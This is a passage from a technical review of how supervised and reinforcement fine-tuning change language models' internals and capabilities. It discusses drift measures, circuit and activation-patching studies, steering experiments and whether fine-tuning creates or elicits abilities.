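| General-Reasoner, SFT | 118.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, thinking off | 129.8 | 70.1 |

The first two models drifted by almost the same amount, but one gained 7.6 points over the base model and the other lost 24.5. Qwen's own version drifted furthest and scored highest. Across the six models, the correlation between drift and accuracy is 0.15, whereas the explanation predicts a strongly negative one. Six models are too few to rule out a relation, but these results don't support the predicted one.

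The results are similar for S1.1 and LIMO, which both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both drifted by 7.5 on the non-reasoning tasks, but S1.1's average accuracy fell by 17 points and LIMO's by about 3.

Part of the mismatch may come from the accuracy scores, since the SFT models seem to have lost some accuracy by failing to answer in the required format. Huan and colleagues describe measuring drift in hidden states taken from the input questions. This measure would miss the problem if a model represented a question much as it did before but wrote an answer that the grader can't parse.

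KL divergence fits Huan and colleagues' account better. On IFEval, it was 0.283 for SFT without thinking and 0.019 for RL, and the SFT model lost 28 points while the RL model gained one. On MATH500, KL divergence was 0.372 for the SFT model and 0.084 for the RL model. They also checked how far down the base model's ranking each model's output tokens were. The average shift was 10.6 places for the SFT model and 0.98 for the RL model.

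In one of their examples of these shifts, the RL model was asked to write a resignation email and wrote one, with only 14 tokens that ranked lower under the base model. The SFT model with thinking had 158 such tokens, including many uses of "wait", "maybe" and "check". It produced thousands of tokens about the wording of the request and never wrote the email. A longer answer has more tokens that can shift, so the counts partly measure length.

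These results don't show that RL itself protects the model. The RL run used a learning rate fifty times lower than the SFT runs, which alone might explain why it stayed closer to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with chosen labels also suggests that SFT can stay close to the base model if its training answers do.

### What correlation across layers can establish

A correlation between a layer's weight change and accuracy can help to predict which training runs will do well. It can't show how much the layer contributed to the gain, as three invented runs illustrate:

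| Run | Weight change at depth 0.6 | Weight change near the output | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 2 points |
| B | 2 | 10 | 4 points |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 points |

The change in the middle layer has a correlation of 1 with the gain, and the change in the output layer has a correlation of 0. But the output layer might still be essential in all three runs, for example because it learns the answer format, which takes about the same amount of change each time. The middle layer might contribute nothing and change more only because the training data are better.

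Correlations across the layers of a single model are weaker evidence still. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between a layer's weight change and the similarity of its hidden states. Both quantities change steadily with depth, so each would also correlate strongly with the layer's number. Neighbouring layers are also not independent observations, so the correlation is less certain than it looks.

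Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared change with importance more directly in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment, question answering and translation, but not on mathematics or code. To estimate how much each connection between components mattered, they hid the key information in a prompt, such as the word "tedious" in a film review, and calculated how the resulting change in that connection's signal would affect the answer.

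This method only approximates the effect of a connection, so the researchers checked it by replacing the signals on the 400 highest-ranked connections. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, mostly not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most.

Li and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that how much a layer changes is a poor guide to its importance, at least for these tasks. But their ranking identifies the components that the *fine-tuned* model uses. Some of these may have had the same function in the base model, in which case they are important but are not where fine-tuning acted.

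They also examined transfer between dissimilar tasks. Training on one usually lowered performance on the other, and the drop was larger when the two shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of this drop. Some of the benefit may arise because freezing limits how much the model can change, but this experiment is closer to a causal test than any correlation between layers.

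Researchers could locate the useful changes by restoring the base model's weights in one block of the fine-tuned model at a time and measuring how much of the gain disappears. But a large drop might mean only that the restored layers no longer work well with the neighbouring layers, which changed along with them during training.

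## Does fine-tuning create capabilities or bring out existing ones?

Fine-tuning on a small dataset seems mostly to strengthen or redirect abilities that a base model already has. But with enough text, supervised training can make a model with no pretraining strong at mathematics or programming. Training on a stronger model's reasoning falls somewhere between these cases, and the evidence about it conflicts.

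If fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, the attention heads that perform a task in the fine-tuned model should already perform it in the base model, though less well. A small change to the base model's hidden states should then produce much of the fine-tuned behaviour, and fine-tuned scores should correlate with the base model's scores when its prompt includes worked examples. If fine-tuning creates abilities, researchers should find new components in the fine-tuned model, and small changes to the base model's hidden states shouldn't help much. The same training might even work on a model that hasn't been pretrained.

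*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't determine whether fine-tuning creates capabilities or brings out existing ones. SFT on good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while RL under tight limits may only amplify what the base model already does.

### Small models with known abilities

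Nobody knows exactly which abilities pretraining gives a large language model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small transformers whose abilities they did know. They compiled some from a program and pretrained others on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string.

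In the main experiment, a model that had mostly practised counting the letter *a* was fine-tuned to count *b*. Some of the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut, because every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore keep its old ability $f$, which counts *a*, and add a small step $g$:

$$\text{answer}(x) = g(f(x)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a *wrapper*. The wrapper correctly gives four for a string with three *a*s and four *b*s, but it also gives four, incorrectly, for a string with three *a*s and six *b*s.

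They looked for wrappers in three ways. *Pruning* deletes chosen neurons, here the ones whose removal most improved the counting of *a*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the model count *a* well again and count *b* worse. *Probing* trains a simple linear classifier to predict a quantity from the hidden states, and in most settings the classifier could still recover the number of *a*s. The pruning result is stronger evidence, because a probe can find information that the model no longer uses.

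*Reverse fine-tuning* retrains the model on its original task to measure how quickly the ability returns. When pretraining had included a fair number of examples of counting *b*, the model relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 updates. When it had included almost none, relearning took about 3,000 updates. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* but had never learned to count *a* needed 4,500 updates and succeeded only with the higher learning rate.

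The researchers repeated the test on models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop using plot twists. Their most effective method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 updates of reverse fine-tuning, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the one that had seen no twists. All but one of the published percentages are rounded sixteenths, so each was probably measured on 16 stories, which would make the gap only four stories. The loss is better evidence, because for the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the comparison models never reached.

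These results show that old abilities survive fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning adds no new ones. Some of the models learned to count *b* during fine-tuning, and counted it correctly even on strings without the shortcut. The thin wrapper appeared mainly when the data offered a shortcut and the learning rate was low. In the compiled models, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut changed which letters the heads attended to.

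### The same heads after arithmetic training

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a real case of transfer. They gave Llama 7B descriptions of what was in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the", which the model had to complete with "apple". Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 66% to 82%, even though the task involves no arithmetic. Because the answer is just the next word, a better answer format can explain little of this gain.

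To find the heads responsible, the team ran the base model on 300 problems and on scrambled versions with other boxes and objects. They copied the signal on one connection from the scrambled run into the normal run and measured the relative change in the probability $p$ of the right object:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p}{p}.$$

If $p$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75, and the connection matters a lot. After dropping heads that contributed very little, the researchers had a circuit of 72 heads, about 7% of the model's total. They then tested the circuit alone, in the base model and in three fine-tuned versions, by replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output.

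| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero, so the fine-tuned models still rely on these heads. But the last column overstates the circuit's part in the *improvement*, because a circuit that had not improved at all would still score 66%, which is 80% of the fine-tuned models' 82%. The original heads account for 7 of the 16 points gained in Goat and 6 of the 16 in FLoat, or about 40%.

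The rest of the gain depends on other heads. Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models separately and found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads performed the same functions as the original ones. Whether this counts as a new mechanism or a bigger version of an old one is partly subjective.

Some attention heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position on, and a last group retrieves the object. In one test, the researchers copied signals from a prompt that asked about the third box into a prompt that asked about the first. The model then named the third object in the second prompt's list.

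Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues argue that instruction tuning fails to improve a model's skills, and that LoRA learns only how to begin a response and which stylistic tokens to use. Goat's result also counts against this broader claim, because Goat used LoRA and improved as much as FLoat on a task where neither of these things should help.

### Patching from one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues developed *cross-model activation patching*. They run the same prompt through the base and fine-tuned models, then replace the outputs of chosen heads in the base model with the outputs of the same heads in the fine-tuned model. The base model finishes the computation with its own weights. If accuracy rises, the copied outputs contain something that the base model lacked but can use.

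Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. Copying the output of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially. This method tests a particular step whose function the researchers have already identified, which swapping whole layers does not do.

The larger effect, from copying the fetching heads' output, does not show that fine-tuning changed those heads. They come last in the chain, so their output reflects every earlier improvement, including those from the additional heads. Copying it could restore the full score even if the fetching heads had not changed. The gain from the position heads is more informative because it shows that some of the improvement happens before the final step. To test whether fine-tuning changed the fetching heads themselves, researchers could run the fine-tuned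 versions on the base model's inputs.

The patching results do establish that the two models' signals are compatible. The fine-tuned model encodes positions in a form that the base model can use, which wasn't guaranteed.

Other circuit studies emphasise what changes. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) scores each connection by multiplying the gradient of the loss by a difference in activations, and keeps those above the 95th percentile. Fine-tuning added and removed connections mainly in the middle layers, while the early layers hardly changed. The paper describes the result as a new circuit. But a connection that rises from the 94th percentile to the 96th counts as new under this cut-off, even if the base model already used it. The scores also depend on gradients, so they have the same weakness as activation patterns.

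Park and colleagues' circuit analysis found new heads after reasoning training. But in models with a switch for turning written reasoning on or off, they found no heads used only for thinking, which complicates the idea of dedicated reasoning parts. With reasoning switched off, the models relied on a broader but less efficient set of heads.

### Steering a base model towards reasoning

Reasoning models often stop, question a step and try something else. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies the origin of this backtracking in an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on a stronger model's reasoning.

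They collected 300 solutions from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked, and fed the same text to the original Llama. From Llama's hidden states in layer 10, they computed the direction

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{before backtracking}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{all}}),$$

using positions about 8 to 13 tokens before the change of course. Adding $v$ to a model's hidden states while it writes is called *steering*.

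Steering the fine-tuned model with Llama's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the fine-tuned model's own hidden states had about the same effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither direction made Llama itself backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

The signal might be something like doubt about the previous step, but the researchers couldn't identify it. It was active in much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and random noise also increased the use of "wait" somewhat. The solutions given to Llama came from another model, so the experiment shows that Llama can detect something about upcoming backtracking, but not that it would ever backtrack itself. Counting "wait" also doesn't measure whether backtracking fixes mistakes.

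In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering could improve answers. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four of the reasoning models had learned through RL, four through SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, and one through SFT followed by RL.

They first used a small sparse autoencoder to sort sentences from each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector to push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. During the test, the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two would have chosen different tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined the category, and the team added the matching vector to the base model. They measured success as

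$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{reasoning}} - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

These are some of the results on MATH500, in percent:

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | RL | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RL | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
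| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | SFT | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | SFT | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 76% for RL and 11% for SFT over three mathematics benchmarks. Their detailed SFT results average 8.5% and come to 11% only if one benchmark is left out, but the gap between RL and SFT is large either way. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while SFT on another model's reasoning gives it new ones. The paper's title therefore fits the RL results much better than the SFT results.

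Control experiments support the method. With the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, full steering recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing categories at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random vectors of the same magnitude made the base model worse. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and none of it for the smaller one.

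Still, "base models know how to reason" is an overstatement, even for RL. During steering, a reasoning model processes every token and signals where the steered model's next step is likely to be wrong. Some of the recovered gap probably also comes from finishing answers or presenting them properly. Before steering, Qwen2.5 32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7B version (71.5%) and the 14B version (77.3%). The largest of the three is unlikely to be the worst at school arithmetic, so it was probably failing to finish or properly present some of its answers.

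This problem doesn't explain the contrast between RL and SFT, because the 32-billion-parameter models share a base model and were tested the same way. A limit of the steering method might explain it, since SFT models may express familiar skills in a style that a few vectors can't reproduce. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their low recovery could come from the vectors. Larger base models also recovered more of the SFT gap, which suggests that pretraining had already given them some of what the training text demonstrates.

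*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes another intervention, on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It treats reasoning as switching between a few internal modes, and reports that transplanting a reasoning model's dynamics into a base model improved the base model's performance on difficult problems. This is consistent with the idea that base models can use signals learned in reasoning training, though they may be unable to produce those signals themselves.

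### Scores with examples and after tuning

Researchers can also compare base and instruction-tuned models by their task scores alone. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and compared their zero-shot scores with those of base models given worked examples in the prompt. Each model trained once on 20,000 examples, and the standard mixture came from 37 of the FLAN tasks. The table gives average scores for Llama 2 13B over three training seeds.

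| Test | Relation to the tuning data | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | unrelated | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | unrelated | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Logical deduction | unrelated | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | unrelated | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | similar tasks included | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
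| MNLI (whether one text implies another) | included | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | included | 50 | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |

(The guessing score for GSM8K makes sense only for a version with answer options, so these results aren't comparable with ordinary GSM8K scores.)

On the unrelated tasks, tuning worked about as well as a few examples, and neither helped on the shuffled-objects task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that pretraining limits what an instruction-tuned model can do. They also trained a model to write its own worked examples before answering. Given those examples, the base model scored 52.0% on GSM8K, so it needed little help to use abilities it already had.

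The correlation between the two sets of scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Two models that guessed on every question would each score about 14% on a test with seven options and 50% on one with two, so their scores would correlate perfectly across tests. Subtracting the score expected from guessing removes this effect and lowers the rank correlation for the study's six unrelated tests from 1.0 to 0.89, so most of the correlation remains.

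The results are very different on the trained tasks. Tuning raised the MNLI score by more than 40 points, while examples in the prompt raised it by 9. The QNLI result is harder to explain if fine-tuning only brings out existing capabilities. QNLI wasn't in the tuning data, and examples didn't lift the base model above guessing, yet tuning raised the score by 10 points. Training on related tasks seems to have taught the model something that these prompts couldn't bring out, though a better prompt might have. Some test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining text.

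### Mathematics without pretraining

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* provides the clearest case of fine-tuning creating capabilities. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz started with Qwen2.5 models of four sizes that had random weights, a short pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, or Qwen's full pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on about 100 billion tokens of either mathematics or programming solutions written by reasoning models.

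| 14-billion-parameter model | MATH500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining, no SFT, lenient marking | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| No pretraining, then SFT | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Short pretraining, then SFT | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pretraining, then SFT | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

A network with random weights has no mathematical ability to bring out, so SFT must have created the ability shown in the second row. Short pretraining closed 84% of the remaining gap in competition mathematics, although it lowered the smallest model's scores. The researchers suggest that general text mainly provides basic language and a better starting point for the weights.

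"Without pretraining" needs some qualification. According to the researchers, modern fine-tuning uses as much text as the pretraining of models such as GPT-3 did, so their SFT could equally be called a narrow form of pretraining. The result also doesn't show how SFT works in a model that already has the ability, because one model can learn mathematics from scratch and reach a similar score to another that draws on what it learned before.

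Training on one domain did not transfer to the other in these experiments. The fully pretrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.1% on MATH500 after training on code, and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics. The researchers take this as evidence that training on one domain is not enough for general reasoning. But the same base model had scored 13.6% on MATH500 under strict marking and 56.5% under lenient marking, so it probably did not forget nearly all of its mathematics. More likely, after so much training on code, it answered mathematics questions with programs and gave no final answer in the required form. Reverse fine-tuning on a few mathematics problems would show whether the ability was still there. In Ren and colleagues' much shorter run, by contrast, training on mathematics with long reasoning raised programming scores.

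### Data, definitions or facts?

The amount of data explains much of the apparent conflict. LIMA's thousand examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and Hassid and colleagues used over 100,000 times as much text. Their models without pretraining did poorly for the first few thousand updates of about 2 million tokens each. A thousand reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each would fill fewer than three such updates. A dataset of that size can't teach a randomly initialized network mathematics, so its effects on a good base model must depend heavily on pretraining.

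Some of the disagreement also comes from how studies define an existing ability. Jain and colleagues count an ability as present if a simple readout of the hidden states gives the right answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues test whether the base model succeeds when given examples, and Venhoff and colleagues test whether steering can produce the behaviour. These standards can give different results for the same model. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has a signal related to backtracking, but steering didn't make it backtrack.

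Even complete knowledge of a model's probabilities might not settle whether fine-tuning created a capability or brought out an existing one. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct decisions, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If fine-tuning raises the chance of each correct decision to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but in practice it couldn't solve the problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid having to choose between the two descriptions by measuring how much information fine-tuning adds.

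Better definitions would not settle one factual question, whether SFT on a stronger model's reasoning adds mechanisms that the base model lacks. The gap between RL and SFT in the steering experiments suggests that it does. The evidence from Llama 7B suggests that fine-tuning can add many heads while keeping the same method, but it concerns one simple task and short arithmetic answers. DeepSeek's SFT models were trained on far more reasoning than LIMO or s1, and Venhoff and colleagues tested no model fine-tuned on only a thousand traces, so the 11% may not apply to small datasets.
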